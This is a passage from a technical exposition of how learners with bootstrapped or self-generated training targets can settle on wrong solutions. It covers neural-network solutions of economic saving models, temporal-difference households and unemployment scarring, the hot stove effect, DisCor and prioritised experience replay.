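The algebra shows that wrong solutions exist, but a neural network might not find them. Kahou, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spooky Boundaries at a Distance*, using a standard growth model in which an economy divides its output between consumption and new capital. They trained networks to satisfy the Euler equation and left out the transversality condition. Two paths satisfy the remaining equations. One leads to a sensible level of capital, and the other to 10 to 20 times as much, with consumption falling towards zero.

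The networks learned the sensible path. Each had about 40,000 weights and trained on only 30 dates, and the researchers repeated the training from 100 random initializations. The solutions were close to exact over the first 30 years, and even 20 years beyond the training dates, the median error in capital was below 0.1%. In a variant of the model with two sensible long-run levels of capital, the solutions also approached the correct level from each starting point the researchers show, although the networks made mistakes near the boundary between the two.

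Kahou and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Very large networks tend to settle on flat, simple functions. A path on which capital explodes is steep, so training avoids it. Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues give some theoretical support for this by proving that, for a class of problems, choosing the least steep solution is enough to satisfy the condition on the distant future.

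The bias towards flat functions can also lead to the wrong answer. In an appendix, Kahou and colleagues trained the network to output consumption and calculated capital from it. This makes the explosive path simple to represent, because consumption on it just falls towards zero, and the networks consistently learned that path. Their Euler errors were tiny, and if anything smaller than those of networks that had found the right answer. The researchers conclude that a small Euler error is not enough to show that a network has solved the problem.

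When an independent solution exists, comparing the policy with it is a better test. In *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use target networks to stabilize training and compare the finished policies with those from value function iteration, a conventional method that works backwards from future values.

Some of this reassurance should carry over to Kuriksha's households, whose networks output savings, the favourable choice. The form of the policy also helps. It is a′ = a + 0.01φ, where φ is the network's raw output, so if φ is flat, the household saves a fixed extra amount, which is the milder of the two biases. To reach the threshold g = r, φ would have to rise by 3.29 for every unit of wealth, so a tendency toward flat functions should keep many households below it.

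But the evidence for this preference comes from networks with far more weights than training points, and the smaller of Kuriksha's networks has only 37 weights. The growth-model networks also trained on fixed dates, whereas an over-saver's records increasingly come from its own years of high wealth. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a 2026 survey, describes how training on data that depend on the policy can destabilise learning. When a program simulates its training data with the current policy, every change in the policy produces unfamiliar inputs, which can cause an even larger change in the next round. The survey reports that training often becomes stable if the network's input is the history of random shocks, because the policy can't affect those. For a saving household, this would stop the policy from changing the inputs, but not from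 changing the target the network is trained to match.

### Adding impatience and income risk

Kuriksha's households are slightly more impatient than the one in the calculation. For them βR is 0.9916, so without risk they would want consumption to fall by about 0.4% a year. They learn to save more only if planned consumption falls faster than that. With labour income of 1, this raises the threshold to about 4.2% at a wealth of 10 and 3.5% at a wealth of 50, so impatience protects households most when they are not yet rich. It also means that g = r no longer satisfies the Euler equation.

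Economists usually assume that βR is below 1. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, explain that this keeps wealth stable and lifetime utility finite. They generalise the assumption to changing returns and show that time iteration then finds the best policy. Time iteration starts with a consumption rule, solves this year's Euler equation assuming the household will follow that rule next year, replaces the rule with the solution, and repeats. This is very close to learning with a target network that stays fixed until the online network has fully adjusted. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) notes that the method works from any starting rule in the permitted class, including one that spends everything.

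The runaway household does not contradict that result, because its policy lies outside the class of policies the result covers. The version by Ma, Song and Toda requires consumption to rise with wealth. In the calculation, consumption falls as wealth rises above the threshold, because a richer household saves more of its labour income. A network built so that consumption always rises with wealth could not represent that fall, although it could still keep a smaller bias for a long time.

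Income risk gives households a reason to save. If next year's consumption is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average marginal utility is 2.2, compared with 1 if consumption is certain to be 1. Some saving that looks excessive in the riskless model is therefore sensible. But this reason weakens as wealth grows, and in the standard model very rich households spend down their wealth. Risk therefore does not justify a policy like agent 5's.

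Risk also makes a hidden bias harder to detect. Kuriksha's yearly productivity shocks have a standard deviation of about 30%. A household whose rule ignores income, as the starting rule does, passes these shocks straight into its consumption. In the example with b = 0.1, the full signal is a consumption gap of 0.103, and averaging eight or nine independent records would reduce the noise to that size. The signal that remains under the household's own plan is only 0.0033, which would take roughly 8,000 records, far more than the 50 years a low-rationality household remembers.

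## Households that learn from estimated future value

A household can also learn to save by estimating how much its savings will be worth to it later. This is closer to Q-learning than Kuriksha's method is, which only compares consumption in neighbouring years. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, which Kaplowitz revised in September 2026, simulates such households to explain why people who have been unemployed spend less for years afterwards, yet spend a large share of any windfall.

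### Learning what savings are worth

Each household earns 1 in a quarter with a job and 0.472 in a quarter without one. It has logarithmic utility, cannot borrow, and earns about 1% a quarter on its savings. An employed household has a 6.1% chance of losing its job each quarter, and an unemployed one has a 39.2% chance of finding work. The household does not know these probabilities. It has a neural network that estimates EV(y, a′), the value it can expect from next quarter onwards if its income is now y and it carries savings of a′ forward. It chooses the a′ that maximises

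u(Ra + y − a′) + β EV(y, a′)

Here a is the savings it already has, R is the gross return, and the discount factor β is 0.97. Next quarter the household learns its new income y′ and calculates the temporal-difference error, which measures how far the new situation differs from what it expected:

δ = β [max {u(Ra′ + y′ − a″) + β EV(y′, a″)} − EV(y, a′)]

The maximum runs over the savings a″ it could choose next. Utility from this quarter's spending cancels out, because the household knew it in advance. The update then moves the network's weights θ at a learning rate η:

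θ ← θ + η δ ∇EV(y, a′)

The estimate EV appears on both sides of the comparison, so the target is bootstrapped. Because there is no target network, the same weights compute EV on both sides.

Kaplowitz first trains the network to match the exact solution, so every household starts with nearly rational values. He then updates it once a quarter, using only that quarter's record. There is no replay buffer, and households never try a savings level just to see what happens. A 50-quarter simulation therefore has 50 updates, as many as Kuriksha's low-rationality households make in a year.

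### How a lost job changes the value curve

A household with correct estimates is still surprised, because each estimate is an average over two possible incomes. Let D be the difference in value between starting next quarter with a job and starting it without one. For an employed household, keeping the job is a good surprise of 0.061D, before discounting, and losing it is a bad surprise of 0.939D, about 15 times as large. For an unemployed household, another quarter without work is a bad surprise of 0.392D. Weighted by their probabilities, the good and bad surprises cancel, so the learning rule does not raise or lower a rational household's estimates on average, although an individual household may have several bad quarters in a row.

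After a bad surprise, the update lowers the estimated value. The network's weights are shared, so the estimate also falls at other savings levels, but in Kaplowitz's account it falls most near the amount the household has just saved. Further unemployment repeats this, and the curve relating savings to estimated value becomes steeper and more curved. The steeper slope makes an extra unit of savings seem more valuable, so the household spends less. The greater curvature makes this extra value fall quickly as savings grow, so a household that receives a windfall saves part of it but soon prefers to spend the rest.

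Kaplowitz also illustrates the mechanism with a quadratic value curve. The numbers below are a separate illustration and do not come from the study. Suppose a household has 2 to divide between spending c and savings a′. It saves until the marginal utility of spending equals the discounted slope of the value curve:

1/c = p − q(a′ − 1)

Here p is the discounted slope at savings of 1, and q is the curvature. If the household receives a small windfall, it spends the share

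q / (q + 1/c²)

| Value curve | p | q | Spending | Share of a small windfall spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad news | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 25% |
| Steeper only | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 22% |
| Steeper and more curved | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 35% |

A steeper slope alone reduces both the household's spending and the share of a windfall it spends. Spending can fall while that share rises only if the curvature also increases.

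A smooth dip in estimated value centred on the household's current savings leaves the slope unchanged at that point and makes a curve that bends downwards less curved there. The slope rises at higher savings, where the estimate recovers, and the curvature rises further up, where the dip flattens out. The mechanism therefore works best for a household that has run down its savings while unemployed and then receives enough money to raise them above the lowered part of the curve.

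An experiment with two households broadly fits this picture. Both start employed, with the same median savings. One is then unemployed for four quarters while the other stays employed. At low savings, the unlucky household then spends less than a rational one would. The lucky household spends more than a rational one at every level of savings, because it has had no reminder of the risk of unemployment. The unlucky household would spend a larger share of a windfall than the lucky one, except very close to zero savings, where the lucky one would spend the larger share.

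### Windfalls and scars in the simulation

The main simulation has 50 households. To measure windfall spending, Kaplowitz pauses their learning and compares what each household would spend with and without a payment of $7,200, which is 78% of an employed household's quarterly income. The payment matches the extra unemployment benefits the American government paid in 2020. The comparison covers households that are unemployed eight quarters after the start, grouped by whether their initial savings were below or above the median.

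Simulated households with low initial savings spend 50 cents of each extra dollar, and those with high initial savings spend 34 cents. The American figures are 53 and 29 cents, but the comparison is inexact because they measure spending within a month of the payment, while the simulated figures cover three months. People usually explain high windfall spending by a shortage of cash, but the payments were large enough to rule this out for both groups.

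Kaplowitz also divided the households by savings at later dates, again measuring their windfall spending eight quarters afterwards:

| Quarters of experience before the division | Low savings | High savings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
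| 40 | 0.56 | 0.59 | −0.03 |

The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level after 5 and 10 quarters, but only at the 10% level in the headline comparison, and it is not significant from 15 quarters on. The gap closes because households with high savings start to spend more of a windfall, while those with low savings hardly change, so it does not indicate a return to rational behaviour. The figures also rest on few households, since only about seven out of 50 are unemployed in a typical quarter at these rates of job loss and job finding.

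The second result is that unemployment has a lasting effect on ordinary spending. Malmendier and Shen (2020), in *Scarred Consumption*, found that Americans who have been through more unemployment spend less, even years later, than others with the same current income, wealth and employment. Kaplowitz tests for this effect with an index that runs from 0 for a household that has never been unemployed to 1 for one that always has been. The index gives more weight to recent quarters but leaves out the latest two. With savings and income held constant, moving from 0 to 1 lowers quarterly spending by 0.038, or about 4% of an employed household's income.

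The corresponding American coefficient is −0.280, about seven times as large as the simulated one. Malmendier and Shen (2023) report similar values in several versions of the estimate. The comparison is rough because the American data come from surveys two years apart and measure spending in logarithms. Still, the simulation reproduces the direction of the effect but only a small part of its size.

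The scar also exists only relative to other learners, since after 50 quarters the learning households as a group spend more than rational ones would. The training method may contribute to this higher spending. Like Kuriksha's households, these are trained with Adam, so a long run of small good surprises can move the weights about as far as a run of large bad ones.

All the households start from one network, which Kaplowitz chose partly by looking at how smooth its curves were. The study lists this as a weakness. Repeating the simulation from other starting networks would show how much the choice of network affects the results.

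### Pessimism as a rival explanation

Malmendier and Shen attribute the scar to beliefs. In their account, people rely too much on their own past to predict the future, so someone who has seen a lot of unemployment expects more of it and saves as a precaution. In a long-running survey of American consumers, people who had lived through higher unemployment were indeed more pessimistic about their finances. Yet past experience of unemployment did not predict lower income over the following eight years, once the researchers controlled for current circumstances. People with more personal experience of unemployment also built up more wealth, about $2,300 over ten years for a typical difference in experience.

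Kaplowitz objects that pessimism cannot explain the windfall spending. The study tests this by multiplying the probabilities of losing a job and of staying unemployed by 1.5, rescaling them to add up to 1 again, and solving the household's problem exactly. The pessimistic household spends less, but it also spends a smaller share of a windfall, as in the "steeper only" row of the quadratic example. The learning household's value curve can change shape in ways that changing these probabilities does not produce.

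This is a good argument against pessimism as the only cause of both patterns, but they may have different causes. Pessimism could produce the scar, while lasting differences in temperament could explain why some people both save little and spend windfalls quickly. Kaplowitz prefers a single explanation that does not require households to differ from the start. However, the simulated households have no explicit beliefs about unemployment, so the survey evidence on pessimism cannot directly test the learning account.

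### How the scar can fade

Kaplowitz's households appear to have lasting scars, errors that ordinary experience removes slowly, rather than locked-in errors, which an agent's learning rule cannot remove using the data its policy produces. But the households' policy does help to preserve their errors.

A household's policy does not affect its income. A household that undervalues its future still finds work at the usual rate, and each new job turns out better than it expected. It cannot avoid this evidence as a commuter can avoid the back road. The policy does determine which savings levels the household visits, and therefore which parts of the curve are updated. Employment status also matters, because new data for the unemployed estimates comes only from periods of unemployment. At the simulated rates, an employed household loses its job about once every four years and then stays unemployed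 for two or three quarters.

The bootstrapped target can also mask an error. If all the estimates are too low by e, next quarter's estimated value is too low by βe, and the surprise reflects only β(1 − β)e, or about 3% of the error. A uniform error does not affect spending, because it leaves the slope of the curve unchanged. But the surprise also reflects little of the error when the household stays within a damaged stretch of the curve. If the household moves to a savings level where the estimate is correct, the surprise reflects 97% of the error. Extra saving can therefore help a scarred household recover by moving it out of the damaged stretch, whereas in the over-saving chase it leads to more extra saving.

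The falling learning rate makes recovery harder. It declines with the square root of time, so by the fiftieth quarter it is a seventh of its starting value. The households therefore learn from a job loss in the first year at a much higher rate than from the later experience that might correct it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* names this schedule after Robbins and Monro, but Kaplowitz points out that their 1951 convergence result requires a slightly faster decline. The simulated households are therefore not guaranteed to return to the rational solution.

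Evidence that households return to the rational policy is limited. In a long run from a single random seed, the policy had drifted back towards the rational one by quarter 240 (60 years), but one run is not enough to tell how often this happens. Kaplowitz says only that long runs appear to converge. The household that Chen and colleagues trained kept cycling around the solution even after finding it.

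Kuriksha's savers cannot expect even such a slow recovery at zero wealth, where the gradient vanishes. *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* describes another trap, in which the agent stops learning because it sees no reason to continue. Ilut and Valchev (2020) simulate households that must work out the best spending rule by thinking, which takes effort. Thinking gives them a noisy but unbiased estimate of the best choice at their current wealth, and they think less in situations they already know well.

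Suppose a household's early hints lead it to spend too much. It runs its wealth down to the borrowing limit and gets used to having little. An ordinary rise in income takes it only to levels of wealth it already knows, so it spends the money without reconsidering. In these simulations the average household spends 29 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 5 cents when households know the best rule. Ilut and Valchev also simulated households that know the best rule but make random mistakes in following it, and those mistakes largely cancelled out. Errors lasted when they were part of the learned rule and kept the household at levels of wealth where it had little reason to revise that rule.

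Unlike these households, Kaplowitz's households update their estimates every quarter, however familiar their situation is, so they have a chance to correct their errors. But constant updating does not help if the agent credits its experience to the wrong cause. Uhlig and Lettau (1999), in *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, studied agents that choose between rules of thumb by averaging how well each has worked. A rule that applies only in good times gets credit for the good times, so the agent may prefer it to a better rule that also applies in bad times. They show that correcting this bias requires solving the full decision problem, which the rules of thumb were meant to avoid.

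## When repeated experience corrects an estimate and when it does not

Most of the simulated households learned from targets that contained their own plans or estimates, but a learner can also go wrong without such targets. If an action returns its true reward every time it is tried, experience corrects overestimates but may never correct underestimates. With bootstrapping, overestimates can persist too.

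### Giving up on the better option

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner's estimate of it is already correct. The risky option gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.6. The learner starts with the risky option, keeps a running average of that option's rewards, and switches to the safe option once the average falls below 0.5. It then gets no new data on the risky option, so the average stays below 0.5 and the learner never switches back.

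The average falls below 0.5 as soon as losses outnumber wins. Wins minus losses is a random walk that starts at 0 and moves up by 1 with probability 0.6 and down by 1 with probability 0.4. The learner leaves when the walk reaches −1. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. Either the first try fails and the learner leaves at once, or it succeeds and the walk must later fall by two steps, each with probability x. So

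x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct because the walk drifts upwards and may never come back down. Two learners in three therefore abandon the better option, and 60% of those do so after a single try.

If the risky option pays with probability 0.4 instead, the safe option is better. The equation becomes x = 0.6 + 0.4x², whose only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 1, so the learner always finds out that the safe option is better. The expected number of tries T satisfies T = 1 + 0.4 × 2T, which gives T = 5.

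The learner cannot detect the mistake afterwards from its data. Any record that ends with the learner leaving has k wins and k + 1 losses. The probability of such a record is 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ᵏ⁺¹ for the good option and 0.4ᵏ × 0.6ᵏ⁺¹ for the bad one. The ratio is 2/3 for every k, so learners that leave a good option have the same mix of records as learners that leave a bad one. In both cases, the mean of their final averages is about 0.16. A learner that initially considered the two cases equally likely would now put the chance of a good option at 40% and its expected payoff at 0.48, so with one choice left to make, it would be right to leave.

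Only more tries can show whether the risky option is good. After switching away from it, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 still picks it on 5% of steps. If the option is good, its average takes about five of these tries, or about 100 steps, to climb back to 0.5. Experience therefore corrects the underestimate, but about 20 times more slowly than it exposes the bad option.

### The hot stove effect

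Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They argued that people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change simply because they repeat what has worked. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are poor.

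Some real commuters resemble the one who never tries the back road. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, cites a study of the London Underground by Larcom, Rauch and Willems. They found that a strike forced commuters to try other routes and that some of them kept the new route afterwards.

The bias can appear even if a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option twice and then takes ten more samples if the average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the first average is 1, the ten new samples lower it to 1/6 on average. If it is −1, the single new sample raises it only to −2/3 on average. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.141, even though each learner simply averages its data.

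Denrell also shows that a Bayesian learner, which accounts for the size of its sample, has no bias on average. Yet more than half of such learners end up with estimates below the mean of their prior, because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. In both cases the distortion fades if the learner keeps sampling.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that, under two conditions, the average of an option's observed results is, in expectation, at or below its true mean. First, a better average must never make the learner less likely to choose that option. Second, when the learner passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Greedy and ε-greedy learners meet both conditions. In a simulation with three options, the greedy learner's estimate of the best one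 stayed too low, while a learner that favoured options with few tries soon estimated it accurately.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, objected that this result could mislead people who use such data. It holds for an option and a time that the analyst fixed in advance. An analyst who stops when the results look good, or reports the option with the highest average, adds an upward bias that can outweigh the downward one. (Q-learning has a related problem, because its target takes the maximum of several estimates.) For an option fixed in advance, they give the bias as

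bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

In the two-option example, after two rounds the learner has tried the risky option once if the first try failed and twice otherwise. The option's average result is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, so the expected average is 0.48, which is 0.12 too low. This bias exists only because good results lead to more tries. Dividing the covariance between the average and the number of tries, 0.192, by the expected number of tries, 1.6, also gives 0.12.

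According to *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), greedy learning succeeds in problems where the exact payoff of a bad choice is enough to show that another choice is better. If the learner in the example were told that the best option always pays 0.6, a payoff of 0.5 would be enough to make it switch back. But the paper also proves that any reasonable algorithm would succeed in such problems, so the success is mostly due to their structure rather than to greedy learning.

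### How bootstrapping removes the protection

These learners at least have corrective feedback, which protects them against overestimates. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) introduced that term in *DisCor* and argued that Q-learning often lacks such feedback. When the target is bootstrapped, the agent compares its estimate on each visit with a number that may also be wrong, so repeated visits may not bring the estimate closer to the true value.

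Their main example is a small tree with seven states: a root, two middle states and four leaves. At each state the agent goes left or right. When it acts at a leaf, it receives a reward and the episode ends.

The target at a leaf is just the reward, so it is always correct. The target at a middle state depends on the estimates for two leaves, and the target at the root depends on the estimates for the middle states. Reliable information therefore has to spread from the leaves up to the root. But the agent passes through the root in every episode, while it reaches any given leaf in only one episode out of four if it chooses at random. With an ε-greedy policy and ε = 0.1, it reaches a leaf that takes two disfavoured moves about once in 400 episodes.

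In a table of values, this would only delay learning. The leaf values would eventually become correct and stay correct, and then so would the values of the states above them. In Kumar and colleagues' example, however, the states fall into two groups whose members share features. When the agent trains the root on targets built from wrong leaf values, the shared features cause some of the leaf values to change too, including any that were already correct. The leaves then produce new wrong targets for the states above them.

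Suppose each root update changes the estimate at a certain leaf by a tenth as much as the estimate at the root, and the agent reaches that leaf once in 20 episodes. Root updates can then shift the leaf's estimate 20 times for each time the leaf's own reward corrects it. More episodes increase both counts but leave their ratio the same.

Even with the same network and rewards, the order of updates makes a large difference. If the agent trains on the leaves first, then on the leaves and middle states together, and finally on the whole tree, almost every target is correct when the agent uses it, and the values settle after a few rounds.

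### Supplying every transition

To measure whether learning corrects errors, Kumar and colleagues define the value error. Let Q* be the true value under the best policy, Qₖ the estimate after k rounds of training, and dₖ the distribution of states and actions that the current policy visits. Then

value error = average of |Qₖ(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| over (s, a) drawn from dₖ

A steady fall in value error towards zero means that training is correcting the estimates that matter to the current policy. But the learner that has abandoned the risky option also has a value error of zero, because it only takes the safe option and its estimate of that option's reward is exact. A low value error is therefore weak evidence of a good policy unless the agent also collects a high return.

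The researchers computed the value error in small grid worlds, where they could work out Q* exactly. In the main experiments they gave the learner every possible transition, so there was nothing left to explore. The policy affected only how much weight each transition received in training. They also checked that the network could represent values close to the correct ones.

Learning still went wrong in several ways. When the weights followed the current policy's visits, the value error fell quickly at first but then levelled off well above zero, and the return was poor. This happened less often when the weights matched a replay buffer, but the value error sometimes jumped after the policy had become almost optimal. In a grid world with sparse rewards, the learner with a replay buffer made little progress.

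One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of bootstrapping. The researchers trained one network on true values and another on bootstrapped targets, then tracked errors in the states that the policy visited most. With true values, errors in those states shrank until learning finished, after about 25 rounds. With bootstrapped targets, errors tended to grow in the more visited states for long periods.

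These experiments rule out missing data and an inadequate network as the main causes in these grid worlds. The problem arises from combining bootstrapped targets, shared weights and a policy that determines what gets the most training. The experiments do not show that bootstrapping is harmful by itself, since tabular Q-learning also bootstraps and converges under the usual conditions.

Changing the last of these can help. *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a plain-language summary by the same researchers on Robohub, describes earlier experiments in which Q-learning did best when it weighted all states and actions equally. That result is consistent with the success of Kuriksha's agents that trained only on outside episodes.

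### A lower bound on the number of updates

Kumar and colleagues also state a theorem that, for some problems with larger trees, Q-learning either never converges or needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) rounds, where γ is the discount factor and H is the depth of the tree. This holds whether the training weights follow the current policy or a replay buffer.

The theorem describes a specially constructed tree with about 2^H states and two actions in each, where only one action at one leaf earns a reward. The learner estimates values as a linear function of a limited set of features, which can represent the correct values almost perfectly. It has access to all transitions, and in each round it fits its targets as closely as the features and weights allow.

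The bound γ^(−H) is about 23,000 when γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000. Kumar and colleagues give a figure of about 10⁹ for the same setting, but their calculation also includes a minimum probability of 1% for each action. With H = 100, the bound is only 2.7 for γ = 0.99, which is no obstacle, but about 38,000 for γ = 0.9. A tree of depth 1,000 also has far more states than any computer could store, so the theorem gives little information about the speed of learning in an ordinary task.

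The proof may also be flawed, because it appears to treat the norm of an inverse matrix as at most one divided by the norm of the original matrix, and in general that inequality runs the other way. If every state had its own feature, exact fitting would recover the reward in the first round, however rarely the policy reached the leaf that holds it, and the reward would propagate to the root in about H rounds. Any exponential delay must therefore come from the shared features. The seven-state tree and the grid worlds are better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem's exact rate is.

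### Giving more weight to reliable targets

DisCor, short for distribution correction, is the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues propose. It leaves the agent's exploration alone and changes how much each stored transition counts in training. They derive an ideal weighting from an upper bound on the value error:

weight ∝ exp(−|Qₖ − Q*|) × |Qₖ − y|

Here y is the bootstrapped target. A transition should count for a lot if its estimate is far from the target, but only if training on it leaves the estimate close to the truth. The agent does not know the truth, so DisCor trains a second network, Δ, to estimate how much error has built up in each value. The target for this network is

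|Q(s, a) − y| + γΔ(s′, a′)

The estimated error of a state thus consists of its own mismatch and the discounted error of the state that follows. DisCor then weights each transition by

w(s, a) ∝ exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the algorithm adjusts τ to the average estimated error. A transition that ends the episode has no next state, so it gets the full weight. In the tree, training therefore concentrates on the leaves first and moves up as their errors shrink.

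The column of three cells from the introduction to Q-learning is a simple test of DisCor's weighting. Suppose the bottom cell's value is wrongly 2 instead of 1, while the middle cell's value is correctly 0.9. The bottom cell has a mismatch of 1, so Δ there is 1. The middle cell's target is 1.8, which is 0.9 too high, and DisCor's estimate of that error, γΔ, is also 0.9. With τ = 1, the record from the middle cell gets a weight of 0.41 and the record from the bottom cell a weight of 1, so training mainly corrects the bottom cell's value, which caused the error in the middle cell's target.

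In practice, the error network starts out untrained and learns from its own bootstrapped targets. In the grid worlds, DisCor did somewhat better with the true errors than with estimated ones, and both versions generally did better than ordinary replay. This suggests that the principle is sound but that estimating the errors reduces its benefit.

The largest gains came on difficult robot tasks. Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous control, and tested the combination on MT10, a benchmark in which one policy must learn ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. Its success rate was one and a half times that of soft actor-critic alone. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for the baseline. On MT50, which has 50 tasks, the baseline stalled for about three million steps while DisCor kept improving.

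Easier benchmarks left less room for improvement. The methods performed about equally on three standard simulated-robot tasks, though soft actor-critic did better than DisCor on one. With noise added to the rewards, DisCor performed best. It also usually improved on a standard deep Q-network in three Atari games. These results come from four training runs per setting, or three for the Atari games, so small differences are weak evidence.

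DisCor can only reweight data that the agent has already collected, so it would not help the learner that has stopped choosing the risky option. That learner's stored tries of the option already have accurate targets, because the targets are the rewards it received, but it has too few tries.

### Why replaying the largest errors can backfire

Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2016, replays a transition more often if its estimate was far from the target, because the agent has most to learn there. As *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes the method, each transition i has a priority pᵢ equal to the size of its last error plus a small constant, and the agent draws it with a probability proportional to pᵢ^α. This distorts the mix of data, so the agent weights each update in proportion to (N × P(i))^(−β), where N is the number of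 stored transitions and P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. The weights fully correct the distortion when β = 1.

A large error does not show whether the estimate or the target is wrong. In the column of cells, the faulty bottom value produces an error of 1 in its own record and 0.9 in the record of the middle cell, whose value was right. With α = 1, prioritised replay draws the two records 53% and 47% of the time, so nearly half of its updates push a correct value towards a wrong target. Kumar and colleagues found that prioritised replay did poorly on the robot-arm tasks and learned slowly in grid worlds with sparse rewards, and gave wrong targets as a likely reason.

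Prioritised replay can also go wrong without bootstrapping, because random rewards produce large errors that learning cannot remove. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) tests it on a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 2 and a risky one that gives 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The risky action's average reward is only 1, but each reward of 100 produces a huge error, so the agent keeps replaying that outcome.

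A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the estimate for the risky action is q. The error is 100 − q after a win and q after a loss, and the correction reduces the effective exponent from α to α(1 − β). Under a squared-error loss the estimate settles where

(q / (100 − q))^(1 + α(1 − β)) = 0.01/0.99

For α = 0.6, a common choice, the results are:

| Correction β | Estimated value of the risky action |
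|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

When β is below 0.7, the agent prefers the worse action. Taking that action more often does not correct its estimate, because the replay rule distorts the new data in the same way. An overestimate can therefore persist despite unlimited experience, even when every target is a true reward.

The experiments match this calculation. With β fixed at 0.4, an agent using ordinary prioritised replay earned 0.95 less reward per choice than one using a corrected version, almost the whole difference between the two actions. With β fixed at 1, the gap disappeared. When β rose gradually towards 1 during training, as is usual, the agent learned to choose the safe action, but late.

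Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's corrected version of prioritised replay uses priorities to choose which state and action to replay, then picks one of the recorded outcomes for that pair at random. They also tested it on five simplified Atari games, adding rare large penalties that left the average reward unchanged. In Freeway, the average score over training was 1.8 with ordinary prioritised replay, 38.6 with the corrected version and 49.1 with uniform replay. In the other four games, the corrected version and uniform replay scored too close together to separate clearly. Removing the distortion recovered most of the lost performance, but priorities brought little advantage over uniform replay in these noisy games.

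The priorities can also become outdated, which creates something close to a hot stove effect inside the replay buffer. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) points out that the agent updates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. A transition whose error was small last time therefore goes a long time without being replayed, even if the network has since changed and its estimate is now badly wrong.

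### What later work kept and changed

The most direct response to DisCor came a year later, in *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2021). DisCor did better than plain soft actor-critic in their robot-arm experiments, which supported part of the original result. But Liu, Xue and colleagues disputed DisCor's aim of making value estimates more accurate, because an agent needs a good policy, and more accurate values do not always produce one sooner.

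Improving value estimates does not always help an agent find the best policy sooner, as a chain of four states shows. In each of the first three states, going left ends the episode with a reward of 2, while going right earns 1 and leads to the next state. The last state offers only an exit worth 2, so the best policy is to go right every time, which earns 5 in total. When all values start at zero, left has the larger error, so prioritised replay concentrates on it. DisCor also concentrates on left, because going left ends the episode and so has a certain target. In a test, DisCor made the values more accurate and prioritised replay reduced the errors faster, but both took longer to find the best policy than training with equal weights.

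Liu and colleagues therefore derived weights from the agent's regret, the difference between the return of the best policy and its own. Like DisCor's ideal weights, theirs favour transitions with accurate values and large remaining errors, but they also favour transitions that the current policy is likely to visit. Weighting by visit frequency caused trouble in the tree, but here a frequently visited state gets a high weight only if its target also seems reliable. The version that keeps DisCor's error network learned faster than DisCor on the robot-arm tasks and reached higher success rates.

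The error network learned slowly in a grid world, so a second version replaces it with the number of steps left until the end of the episode, because targets near the end should contain less accumulated error. This version produced more accurate values than DisCor in the grid world and did better than the other methods on four of six simulated control tasks. It helps little when episodes have no natural end, as in a task where a simulated robot runs until time is up. It is also unreliable when goal positions are random, since the same state may be close to the end in one episode and far from it in the next.

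Other methods keep the leaves-first order without estimating errors. Reverse experience replay, the subject of *A Tighter Convergence Proof of Reverse Experience Replay* (2024), trains on a stored sequence of transitions starting with the last one. Topological experience replay, which *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) describes among DisCor's successors, arranges the agent's experience in a graph that records which values depend on which others. Both require the agent to have reached the informative states at least once.

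## Overestimated actions in actor-critic learning

Q-learning finds the highest-rated action by comparing all of them, which is easy in a game with four buttons. A walking robot chooses a force for every joint, so it has infinitely many actions and cannot compare them all. Actor-critic methods, which also trained some of the simulated households, use a second network instead. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and training adjusts the weights φ of the actor, the policy π, to raise the critic's rating of the action it chooses:

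change in φ ∝ average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇φπ(s)

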